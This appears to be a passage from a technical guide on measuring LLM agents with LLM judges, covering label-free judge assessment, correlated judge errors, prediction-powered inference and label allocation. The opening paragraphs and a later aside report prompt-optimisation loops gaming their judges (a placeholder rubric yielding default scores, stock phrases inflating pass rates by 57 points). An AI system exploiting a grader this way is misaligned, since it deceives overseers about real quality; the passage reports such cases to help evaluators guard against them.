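In another run, the loop was rewriting the judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to expert ones. One version replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing scores that the scoring program could read, so the program silently substituted a 3 for each one. Since 3 was closer to the experts' average than the original ratings were, the typical error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the loop promoted that version. The fault was in the scoring program, but the loop exploited it in the same way.

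These reports come from one practitioner, who used suites of 9 to 100 cases and single runs, so they show what can happen but give little evidence of how often. Wahi responded by giving fixed checks priority over an LLM reviewer's opinion. An edit fails if it breaks the output format, adds too many examples or tells the agent to read files it shouldn't. The loop also reverts an edit if the pass rate on the training cases falls. Over about 50 iterations, the checks stopped 13 changes, six of them because the pass rate fell, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

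For free-form answers, the pass rate still depends on a judge. The block of standard phrases would have raised the pass rate without breaking the format. A separate measure of whether the agent had found the faulty clauses revealed the trick. The shop has a similar measure in the rubric items that code checks. If the judged items improve across many tasks while the code-checked refunds and amounts stay the same or get worse, a person should read those pairs before the gate promotes the edit.

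## What can be learnt about a judge without any labels

The last section's calculations treated the judge's true-pass and false-pass rates as known. Measuring them requires someone to label which replies are good, and the shop has no such labels yet. It has only verdicts, but it can collect as many as it likes, using several judges and prompts.

### One pass rate fits many success rates

Suppose the judge passes 69% of the incumbent's replies. In the last section's notation,

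$$0.69 = ap + b(1-p).$$

This is one equation with three unknowns, and very different agents satisfy it:

| True success rate ($p$) | True-pass rate ($a$) | False-pass rate ($b$) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 45% | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| 85% | 0.80 | 0.07 |

A poor agent graded by a lenient judge looks the same as a good agent graded by a strict one. Collecting more verdicts makes the 69% more precise but doesn't help to choose between the rows.

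Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that adding judges, prompts or repeats doesn't narrow the range of possible success rates unless something is known about the judges' errors. Good and bad replies could receive exactly the same mix of verdicts, in which case the verdicts contain no information about quality and any success rate from 0 to 100% fits them. Assuming that good replies are at least as likely to pass as bad ones isn't enough, because the two mixes could still be equal. A valid 95% confidence interval based on verdicts alone would have to cover the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time, however large the sample.

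Knowing limits on the judge's error rates narrows the range. If the shop knew that the judge passes at least 85% of good replies and fails at least 75% of bad ones, the true success rate would have to be between $(0.69-0.25)/0.75 = 59\%$ and $0.69/0.85 = 81\%$. But the shop would need labelled replies to establish those minimum rates, and a 22-point range is much wider than the effect of most edits.

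A judge that usually agrees with people can still give a misleading pass rate. In the legal test from *Beyond Case Law*, the judge and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers, but the judge passed 62.1% and the raters passed 72.0%.

Comparing two versions leaves the same ambiguity. In the last section's example, the pass rate rose from 69.0% to 69.6% while true success fell by 4 points. If the judge had continued to pass 90% of true successes and 20% of failures, the same two pass rates would have meant a true gain of 0.9 points.

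### How three judges can reveal their own accuracy

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published what is now a classical method for estimating observers' error rates without labels. It needs at least three judges and assumes that their errors are independent given the truth. Among the bad replies, for example, knowing that one judge was fooled must not change the chance that another was.

Pass-or-fail verdicts from three judges can form eight patterns. Their frequencies add up to 1, so seven are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns: two error rates for each judge and the true success rate. Two judges would give only three free frequencies for five unknowns, which is one reason to bring in labels. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) fitted the model to two LLM classifiers and used 400 human annotations to set the starting values.

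The accuracies come from how often the judges agree. If judges 1 and 2 make independent errors, the excess of their joint passes over what their separate pass rates would predict is

$$c_{12} = p(1-p)(a_1-b_1)(a_2-b_2).$$

Similar equations hold for the other two pairs. Combining them gives

$$\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}} = p(1-p)(a_1-b_1)^2,$$

which shows how well judge 1 separates good replies from bad ones, apart from the factor $p(1-p)$. The frequency with which all three judges pass a reply then determines $p$. In practice, a program typically starts from majority votes, estimates each judge's error rates against them, uses those rates to update the probability that each reply is good, and repeats until the numbers settle.

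Suppose all three judges have the same error rates. The explanations that one judge couldn't tell apart now predict different results:

| True success rate | All three pass | Two pass | One passes | None pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 51% | 20% | 13% | 15% |
| 45% | 46% | 23% | 22% | 9% |
| 85% | 44% | 33% | 11% | 13% |

Even then, the first row could equally come from an agent with a 30% success rate whose judges pass 20% of good replies and 90% of bad ones. The usual solution is to assume that the judges do better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which fits the model to LLM verdicts, chooses the explanation that agrees with the majority votes. If most of the judges prefer a confident wrong reply to a hesitant right one, this choice reverses the results.

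### Judges that make the same mistakes

Independence is the harder assumption to defend. Suppose the shop's true success rate is 70%, and half of the wrong replies are so convincing that all three judges treat them like good ones. Each judge passes 90% of the good and convincing replies and 20% of the rest. The verdicts then have the same patterns as they would if the agent had an 85% success rate and the judges' errors were independent. Dawid and Skene's method would estimate a success rate of 85% and a false-pass rate of 0.20, when the real false-pass rate is 0.55. The model would fit perfectly, and adding a hundred judges that are fooled by the same replies would leave the estimate at 85%.

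LLM judges can share blind spots for many reasons. Chen and colleagues list the use of the same training data, benchmarks and alignment procedures, as well as training on one another's outputs, and therefore drop the independence assumption.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models' mistakes overlap. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If the actual figure is 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The paper's measure, CAPA, also takes account of the models' confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Independent errors give a score of 0.

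The researchers then had nine models judge other models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions, without showing them the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because more accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

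Using judges from different companies, the obvious remedy, may be getting less effective. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. This held even when the researchers compared only models from different developers. Their evidence is correlational and comes from older models' answers to multiple-choice questions.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) directly measured the overlap in verdicts between LLM judges and another type of judge, a decision model. On 92 errors that a decision model had made on medical conversations, three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 55.8% of their verdicts, compared with the 27.5% expected if errors were independent. Across several datasets, the median of the three LLM judges also matched the wrong answer on 73 of 84 errors that a decision model had made with high confidence.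 These figures may overstate how often judges share errors, because the label is sometimes wrong when every judge disagrees with it.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between judges that share prompts or types of failure. Such a model can stop two nearly identical judges from counting as independent, but it needs its own assumptions about how errors are related. It would correct nothing in the shop's example, because the patterns there look exactly like those from independent errors.

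### What consistency checks can expose

The shop can still find faults in a judge by changing something and seeing how the verdict responds.

| Check | What it can expose | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of two replies | Verdicts that depend on position | The same wrong choice in both orders |
| Repeat the same input | Random variation | A mistake the judge makes every time |
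| Reword the prompt or the reply | Dependence on wording | A wrong belief that survives rewording |
| Damage a good reply | Insensitivity to that kind of fault | Other kinds of fault |
| Ask a judge from another family | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes that both models make |

If a judge fails a check by changing its verdict when nothing relevant has changed, at least one of the verdicts is wrong. Passing is much weaker evidence that the judge is reliable, because a biased judge can also pass. For example, a judge that always chooses the longer reply gives the same verdict in both orders, on every repeat, and after any rewording that preserves length. It always agrees with a second judge that has the same bias, and it passes the damage test if the damage consists of deleting a sentence.

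Real judges can also be consistent but inaccurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an experiment in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. Work cited in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found that judges that are stable under irrelevant edits can also be insensitive to edits that should matter.

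Agreement between model families is the most persuasive of these checks because it resembles a second opinion, but it doesn't show whether the judges are right. Judges can also agree on a question that experts haven't settled. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a study of the Thai bar exam, includes an answer that received 1, 7 and 8 points from three human examiners, and 5.5, 6 and 5.5 from LLM judges from three companies. One examiner gave only 1 point because the candidate had left out the decisive section of the law. LLM judges flagged the same omission but rated the reasoning acceptable. Their close agreement isn't evidence of which standard the exam should apply.

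### Damaged replies are labels of a limited kind

The damage test differs from the others because the right verdict is known. If the shop takes an approved reply and changes the refund from £40 to £400, the new reply is wrong, so nobody has to read and label it. The judge should also assess the original reply, since a judge that rejects everything would catch every damaged reply. The shop can also show the judge both replies together, and the judge should choose the original.

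The judge's reasons need checking too. If the judge rejects the £400 reply because of its greeting, it hasn't detected the fault. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* scores each finding by the reason given, because on the paper's task a judge can easily flag a document for the wrong reason.

*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, uses whole answers of known quality instead of small edits. For each case, three judges also grade the reference solution, the solution to a different case and an answer that only repeats the facts. The reference solution should score near the top and the other two near the bottom. A judge that can't tell the reference solution from the other two is useless, but this is far easier than finding one wrong inference in an otherwise competent essay.

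The same gap limits what planted errors can establish. Suppose the judge passes 90% of approved replies and 10% of replies with planted errors. If these rates applied to real traffic, a 69% pass rate would mean a true success rate of $(0.69-0.10)/0.80 = 74\%$. But the agent's real mistakes are likely to be harder to spot than planted ones. A changed number often contradicts the sentence next to it, while a reply based on a misunderstood policy is consistent throughout. If the judge passes 46% of the agent's wrong replies, the same 69% pass rate means a true success rate of only 52%.

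Damage based on past failures should be more realistic. The shop could take a correct reply about a gift order and change it to say that the refund goes to the recipient, keeping the same length and tone. A model can produce many such versions, but a person should check that each is wrong, which is a form of labelling. Planted errors also cover only mistakes that somebody has thought of, so the false-pass rate on damaged replies is probably lower than the real one.

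### Judges with and without a reference

An experiment with finance professionals shows how far a well-run judging procedure can be from an accurate one. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), the professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200. Human annotators gave three verdicts on each response, and the researchers left out the 14% of responses without a clear consensus.

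Five of the models then acted as judges. Every verdict was the majority of five runs, and the judges saw each pair of responses in both orders. Rewording the prompt for single responses made no meaningful difference. The procedure therefore dealt with most of the faults that swapping the order, repeating the runs and rewording the prompt can expose.

The table gives Cohen's κ between judge and experts. It separates questions the judge had answered correctly itself from those it had got wrong.

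| Judge and its own answer | Pairs, no reference | Pairs, human reference | Single, no reference | Single, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, right | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, wrong | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, right | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, wrong | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

On questions GPT-4o had got wrong, its verdicts on single responses were little better than chance. These questions were presumably harder, but difficulty alone can't explain the result, because GPT-4o reached 0.81 on them when given a human reference. The scores for pairs also overstate how well the judge would compare two versions of the shop's agent. Every pair contained one correct and one incorrect response, often with a large difference in quality, while the two versions will often produce replies that are about equally good.

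Letting the judge write its own reference didn't solve the problem. On the questions GPT-4o had got wrong, this lowered its agreement on pairs from 0.30 to 0.16. A slightly wrong reference could be worse than none. On questions GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across the five judges was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with one that people had deliberately falsified. It was 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after experts had confirmed them, and 0.69 with human-written references. A model can therefore draft the references, but a person must check them, because 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references in the older benchmark were wrong or badly reasoned.

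The agent's failures are concentrated on requests that are difficult for its own model, and a similar judge is likely to misjudge the same ones. Checked references are therefore still useful, even though newer judges can answer more questions and should need them less often. Each reference takes some of the shop's expert time, but it can be reused for every later candidate.

A reference answer is less useful when it conflicts with the judge's prior knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and found that judges often graded by their prior knowledge instead. A shop with an unusual returns policy could have the same problem even with correct references, because the policy differs from what the judge learned in training.

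References work best when there is only one acceptable answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge with a reference reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 on 500 pairs, compared with 0.852 when it had the relevant knowledge instead and 0.645 when it had neither. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on correct and incorrect items, so guessing scores 0.5. On 310 summaries, where many versions are acceptable, a reference led the judge to object to more correct sentences, though the increase was statistically clear under only one of two scoring methods. For a reply about a rude courier, the shop should probably give the judge a list of necessary points instead of one reference reply.

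### When competent people disagree

The discussion so far has assumed that each reply has one correct verdict. Dawid and Skene's model assumes this too, so it would treat a reasonable difference of opinion about tone as someone's error. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that human annotations may be an unreliable standard, which is part of the case for assessing judges without them.

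*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how disagreement can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. Suppose staff say whether the tone of 100 replies is suitable. The tone is clearly suitable in 40 replies and clearly unsuitable in 20, and either answer is reasonable for the other 40. Forced to choose, the staff call all 40 arguable replies suitable. Judge A does the same, but it also calls eight of the clearly unsuitable replies suitable. Judge B gets all 60 clear cases right and calls the arguable ones unsuitable. Judge A agrees with the staff on 92 replies and Judge B on only 60, although Judge B never gave an unreasonable verdict.

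The paper instead proposes asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable. In a test with five LLM judges and a set of online comments rated for toxicity, the usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one this approach selected. A later version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models and reports a maximum performance loss of 31%.

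The result of the toxicity test depends on a guess about how people would have rated the comments. The original ratings combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one option, so the researchers had to guess how often someone who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". If the share was 30%, the judge with the highest ordinary agreement made the same allow-or-suppress decision as people on 55% of comments, compared with 84% for the best judge available. If it was 20% or less, ordinary agreement selected the best judge.

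The practical advice doesn't depend on that guess. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than anything else they varied. One rating with an explicit option for arguable cases worked about as well as three without it. The shop's staff should therefore be able to answer "either is acceptable", and the gate can treat those cases as ties. Disagreement among people is a reason to record their views more fully, but it doesn't make agreement among models a better standard.

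### Where an unlabelled judge may be good enough

Some decisions don't require an accurate success rate. A team with 20 candidate edits may only want to discard the five worst before spending money on the full suite. If the judge's mistake leads the team to discard a good edit, the team can propose it again.

This works best for large losses. Suppose a candidate's pass rate falls from 69% to 40%. If its true success rate is still 70%, the judge's true-pass rate must have dropped from 0.90 to 0.57 or less. That could happen if the edit changed the format of every reply, but a person would notice after reading a few. If there is no such change, the agent has almost certainly got worse.

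A large gain is weaker evidence, because a loop keeps the changes that raise the judge's score. The pass rate can rise from 69% to 85% without any real improvement if the judge's false-pass rate increases from 0.20 to 0.73. That is a big increase, but stock phrases alone raised the pass rate in Wahi's contract-checking loop by 57 points. The shop can reasonably let a judge that hasn't been checked against labels stop a candidate, but it shouldn't let that judge promote one.

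The other favourable case is a task that is much easier to check than to do. Writing a good reply to an angry customer takes skill, but careful reading is enough to tell whether it answers both of the customer's questions. Goel and colleagues say models have shown promise as supervisors on such tasks, but warn that a shared taste in style could still affect the scores. Checking isn't always easier, however, and on the finance questions, judges without a reference had trouble grading what they couldn't answer.

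The shop can often create the advantage by asking the judge a narrower question. The judge needs to know the whole returns policy to decide whether a reply is correct, but not to decide whether it contradicts a quoted paragraph. Damaged replies work well as a test of the narrower question because a reply can fail it in fewer ways, and the shop can plant most of them. A judge that catches nearly all of the planted contradictions and doesn't flag the originals is good enough to flag replies for staff to read. The shop still can't use its pass rate to determine whether an edit gained or lost 2 points.

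## Using a small number of labels to make a judge usable

A judge's verdicts can't show how often the judge is wrong, but a few dozen labels can. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the outputs that the judge has graded, separately for each version of the agent.
2. Have people label each output good or bad without seeing the judge's verdict or which version wrote it.
3. Compare labels with verdicts to estimate the judge's errors on each version.
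4. Correct the judge's pass rate and report the result with its margin of error.
5. Repeat when the agent, the judge or the mix of tasks changes.

The sample has to be random because staff who choose the replies tend to pick ones that look odd, where the judge is probably wrong more often. Staff shouldn't see the judge's verdict because it may sway them. If they accepted half of the judge's mistakes, a judge that is wrong 13% of the time would seem to be wrong only 6.5% of the time. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of how models interpret public comments, the annotator labelled 40 comments without seeing any model's output.

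Suppose the shop's judge has graded several thousand of the incumbent's replies and passed 69%. Staff label 50 of them:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Staff say good | 30 | 3 |
| Staff say bad | 4 | 13 |

As before, the agent's true success rate is 70%, and the judge passes 90% of good replies and 20% of bad ones. The shop doesn't know any of these figures. From its labels alone, it estimates a success rate of 33/50, or 66%, with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

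### Two ways to correct the pass rate

One correction inverts the judge's error rates. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. If $\hat p$ is the share of outputs the judge passes, and $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ are its estimated true-pass and false-pass rates, the corrected success rate is

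$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - \hat b}{\hat a - \hat b}.$$

Here $\hat a = 30/33 = 0.91$ and $\hat b = 4/17 = 0.24$, which gives 67.5%. When the judge has graded a very large number of outputs, the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{a-b}\sqrt{\frac{\theta^2 a(1-a)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 b(1-b)}{m_0}},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of good and bad outputs among the labels. With 35 good and 15 bad, the average for this agent, the standard error is 6.7 points. That is slightly worse than ignoring the judge, because dividing by $a-b$ magnifies every error in the estimated rates.

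Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't estimate the two error rates. It takes the judge's average over all outputs and adds the average difference between label and verdict on the labelled ones:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(y_j - \hat y_j),$$

where $y_j$ is the label and $\hat y_j$ the verdict, each 1 for good and 0 for bad. Staff called 33 of the 50 replies good and the judge passed 34, so the estimate is 69% minus 2 points, or 67%.

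Plain PPI gives the judge's verdicts full weight even when they are noisy, and a tuned version, PPI++, reduces that weight. When the verdicts are pass or fail, a simple calculation gives practically the same answer as PPI++. Of the 34 labelled replies the judge passed, 88% were good, and of the 16 it failed, 19% were good. The judge passed 69% of all the replies it judged and failed 31%, so the estimated share of good replies is $0.69 \times 0.88 + 0.31 \times 0.19$, or about 66.7%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this estimate and well-tuned PPI++ are equally precise in large samples, and that standard methods can't do better without further assumptions.

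| Method | Estimate from these labels | Typical standard error | Labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 66.0% | 6.5 points | 50 |
| Inverting error rates | 67.5% | 6.7 | 46 |
| Plain PPI | 67.0% | 5.1 | 81 |
| Best combination | 66.7% | 4.7 | 96 |

The judge therefore almost doubles the value of the labels if the shop combines the two well and has thousands of judged outputs. If the judge has graded only the suite's 150 tasks, including the 50 with labels, the lowest achievable standard error is 5.3 points, about what 74 labels would give without the judge.

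None of these methods can distinguish a 4-point regression from noise. Even the best combination has a 95% margin of about 9 points either way for one version, and comparing two versions adds the second version's uncertainty. For the candidate in the earlier example, which succeeds 66% of the time and whose bad replies pass 30% of the time, 50 labels per version give a standard error of 7 points for the difference. Detecting the regression 80% of the time would take almost 1,000 labels per version. The shop can compute the margin with the bootstrap, which redraws the tasks at random many times and recalculates the result each time. Each redraw should keep both versions' outputs for a task together.

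### Why each version needs its own labels

Labelling the incumbent's outputs once and reusing the correction avoids labelling every candidate, but whether this works depends on what has changed. Suppose a later version succeeds only 50% of the time, but the judge still passes 90% of good replies and 20% of bad ones, so it passes 55% overall. Adding PPI's old average correction of about 1 point would give 56%, while inverting the error rates gives the correct 50%. This is the main reason Lee and colleagues prefer inversion. In their simulations, inversion stayed unbiased when the labelled outputs had a different success rate from the outputs under test, but PPI did not.

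But an edit can also change the judge's error rates. If the shop used the incumbent's error rates for the 66% candidate, inversion would give a 0.9-point gain instead of the 4-point loss.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can fail on real data. Two judges graded answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. For the judge Mistral Large, the gap between the true-pass and false-pass rates was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in points, with 95% intervals for the methods that used separate labels.

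| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Inversion, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Inversion, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

Using shared error rates gave a worse estimate than the raw result, and its interval excluded zero, so the wrong answer also looked certain. Only PPI++ got the direction right, but it overstated the lead by about 9 points.

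Fiedler suggests comparing the gap $a-b$ between the versions before sharing a correction. If the gaps clearly differ, the correction shouldn't be shared, but sharing can be unsafe even when they don't. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and their gaps were not clearly different, yet shared inversion put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind. The check is also weak with few labels. Among 50 labelled replies per version, about 15 to 17 are bad, so the difference between two false-pass rates has a standard error of about 15 points. A rise in the false-pass rate from 20% to 30%, which was enough to hide the regression, would usually go unnoticed. The shop should therefore label each version separately by default.

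### Why a judge saves at most half the labels on the best agents

In the worked example, 50 labels with a judge are worth 96 without one. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that on strong agents the saving can't be much larger than this. With unlimited verdicts, a judge multiplies the value of the labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. If the judge is right about the outputs at least half the time but no more often than the agent succeeds, then $\rho^2$ is at most one half. The factor is therefore at most two, however many verdicts the shop collects.

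This is because agreement is easy to achieve when most outputs are good. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time but provides no information. A judge that passes a random 90% of outputs agrees 82% of the time and gives the right average, but it is equally useless because the shop needs as many labels to confirm that average as to measure it directly. A useful judge has to identify the few failures, and a judge that makes as many mistakes as the agent can't do this well. At best, it catches every failure and its only mistakes are rejecting good outputs. The factor is then twice the agent's success rate, which is 1.8 for a 90% agent and 1.4 for a 70% one.

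The theorem doesn't strictly cover the shop's example, because the judge is right about 87% of the replies and the agent succeeds on only 70%. Dorner and colleagues extend it to cases where the judge makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the agent, with $\varepsilon$ at most 1. The limit is then $2/\varepsilon$. For the shop, $\varepsilon$ is 13/30, so the limit is 4.6. The actual factor is only 1.9, so a judge that is more accurate than the agent doesn't guarantee a large saving.

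The theorem's most important assumption is that judging is about as hard as doing the task. The reduction in labels can be larger when judging is much easier, such as when the judge only has to compare a reply with a quoted policy. The theorem also assumes that the labels come from a simple random sample and that the estimate is unbiased. In the researchers' tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it helped to let the judge report its confidence instead of a pass or fail, but the reduction was still less than twofold when the agent was as good as the judge or only slightly weaker.

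Later work has improved the estimates but not changed this conclusion. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 as a judge of people's preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. The gap between its true-pass and false-pass rates was 0.46 for one pair of models and 0.14 for the other two. With 41 to 49 labels, the best methods gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide on average, while inversion gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide. The labels alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide by the usual formula, so the judge added little or nothing.

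Lee and colleagues compared inversion with using the labels alone. Inversion was not more precise with any of the seven judges they tested on chatbot preferences, although it came close with Claude Opus 4.6. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough for inversion to be more precise. Better judges help when the task stays the same, but a team that upgrades its judge often upgrades its agent too, and the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the agent.

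### Putting limits on the judge's errors

One way round the theorem is to accept a little bias in exchange for less random error. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, do this by restricting the error rates that the estimate may use. Their method looks for the values of $\theta$, $a$ and $b$ that best explain the labels and the verdicts together. For the shop's 50 labels, it maximises

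$$30\ln(\theta a) + 3\ln\big(\theta(1-a)\big) + 4\ln\big((1-\theta)b\big) + 13\ln\big((1-\theta)(1-b)\big) + n_1\ln p + n_0\ln(1-p),$$

where $p = a\theta + b(1-\theta)$, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of unlabelled replies that the judge passes and fails. Without restrictions, this is as precise in large samples as the best combination above.

The restrictions are ranges for $a$ and $b$, calculated from the same labels. Shen and colleagues use 75% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 75% probability if every error rate was equally plausible beforehand. For the shop, the true-pass rate would have to lie between about 0.82 and 0.94 and the false-pass rate between 0.15 and 0.38. The unrestricted fit gives 0.91 and 0.24, so the limits would not change it. They matter when a small, unlucky sample of labels would otherwise produce an implausible fit.

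In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the limits reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation, by up to about 9%. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest reductions when labels were scarce. If the shop achieved these best-case reductions, its standard error would fall from 4.7 points to about 4.5 with the limits or 3.9 with the grouping. The judges in the main tests were much larger than the models they graded, which is a favourable setting.

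Wrong limits cause an error that more data won't remove. With many verdicts and fixed error rates, assuming a true-pass rate 5 points too high would lower the shop's estimate by about 5 points. Assuming a false-pass rate 5 points too high would lower it by about 2, because bad replies are less common. Limits carried over from an earlier version of the agent are especially risky, since editing the agent may have moved the judge's error rates outside them. The theory also covers only fixed error rates, and Shen and colleagues note that it doesn't account for using the same labels twice.

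### Spending labels on a before-and-after comparison

The gate depends on the difference between two versions of the agent, and most tasks contribute nothing to that difference. If pairs are chosen at random, most of the labels therefore go to pairs of equally good replies. It is better to label every pair on which the versions appear to differ, plus a random sample of the apparent ties.

Suppose the judge gives the two versions different verdicts on 18 of the 150 tasks, favouring the candidate on 11 and the incumbent on 7, which puts the candidate ahead by four. Staff read all 18 pairs and a random 32 of the 132 apparent ties, which takes two and a half hours at three minutes a pair.

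| | Pairs | Pairs labelled | Candidate better | Candidate worse | Tasks each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees a difference | 18 | 18 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Judge sees a tie | 132 | 32 | 0 | 1 | 4.1 |

Each label has to count for the number of tasks it represents. If $d_i$ is 1 when the candidate is better, −1 when it is worse and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that staff would label pair $i$, the estimated difference over $N$ tasks is

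$$\hat D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}}\frac{d_i}{\pi_i}.$$

The 18 apparent differences add up to a net loss of 2 tasks, and the single loss in the sample of ties counts as 4.1 tasks after weighting. The candidate is therefore behind by 6.1 tasks, or 4.1 percentage points. Without the weights, three net losses in 50 labels would look like a 6-point drop. The estimated drop would be only 1.3 points if the ties had not been sampled, because the judge missed the same kind of mistake among the ties as among the apparent differences.

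With this design the standard error is 3.7 points, compared with 4.9 for 50 random pairs. The loss is still uncertain, and the estimate depends heavily on one reply. But a gate that requires evidence of no harm would reject this candidate, whereas a gate based on the judge's own count would have promoted it. Labelling all 150 pairs would reduce the standard error only to 2.8 points, so the shop would then need more tasks as well as more labels. Even if the 32 sampled ties had included no losses, the full set of 132 could still contain about ten.

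The weights are easy to forget. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) compared systems that propose research questions in astronomy, using a sample balanced by the judge's verdicts. Balancing gave every system a similar mix of verdicts, which erased the differences between them, so the researchers had to draw a second sample of 40 random questions from each of four systems. One judge in the study also never used the verdict "refuted", which made comparisons on that verdict meaningless. The shop can check for this for free, before it pays for labels, by counting how often the judge gives each verdict.

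Lee and colleagues propose another way to allocate labels, by setting the numbers of good and bad outputs to make inversion as precise as possible. For the shop, this would mean labelling about 31 good replies and 19 bad ones instead of the expected 35 and 15. That hardly changes the standard error, and staff can't know which replies are good until they have labelled them.

### How good the labels have to be

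These corrections treat the labels as the truth, so any mistakes in the labels carry over into the result. If staff misjudge 5% of good replies and 5% of bad ones, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time appears to succeed 68% of the time, and collecting more labels of the same quality doesn't fix the error. The mistakes do less damage when comparing two versions of the agent, as long as they are equally common on both, in which case they shrink the measured difference by a tenth.

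How well people agree depends heavily on the question. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators checked chatbot replies for one specific violation at a time and agreed on 88.9% of them, with a Cohen's κ of 0.76. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), annotators decided whether a model had given in to a user's challenge. Their κ with each other was only 0.395, and the LLM judge's κ with them was similar, at 0.405 to 0.469. Most of the disagreement was about partial cases. That comparison covers just 30 items, but it shows why a judge's low agreement with people is hard to interpret when people don't agree with each other either. Before attributing low agreement to the judge, the shop should have two people label some of the same replies and clarify the criteria on which they differ.

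*AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, used a reasonable protocol for collecting labels. At least two people labelled each of 300 answers using the question and a reference answer, and a third person settled disagreements. Having a model write the labels is cheaper, but then they only measure the judge's agreement with another model, as with most of the software examples in Wahi's field trial.

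People's standards can also change while they work. In 2024, Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading helps them discover their criteria. After reading 20 replies, for example, a staff member may decide that every refund message should say when the money will arrive. If staff labelled the incumbent's replies in March and the candidate's in June, and in between began to reject 5% of the replies they used to accept, an unchanged agent would appear to lose 3.5 points. The shop can prevent this by having staff label both versions' replies in the same session, mixed in random order. Staff should first try the criteria on a few practice replies, agree on the wording, and discard the practice labels. If the criteria still change partway through, they should relabel the earlier replies.

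### What to redo after a change

Labels describe particular outputs, so they stay valid until the criteria change. How much work the shop has to repeat depends on what has changed.

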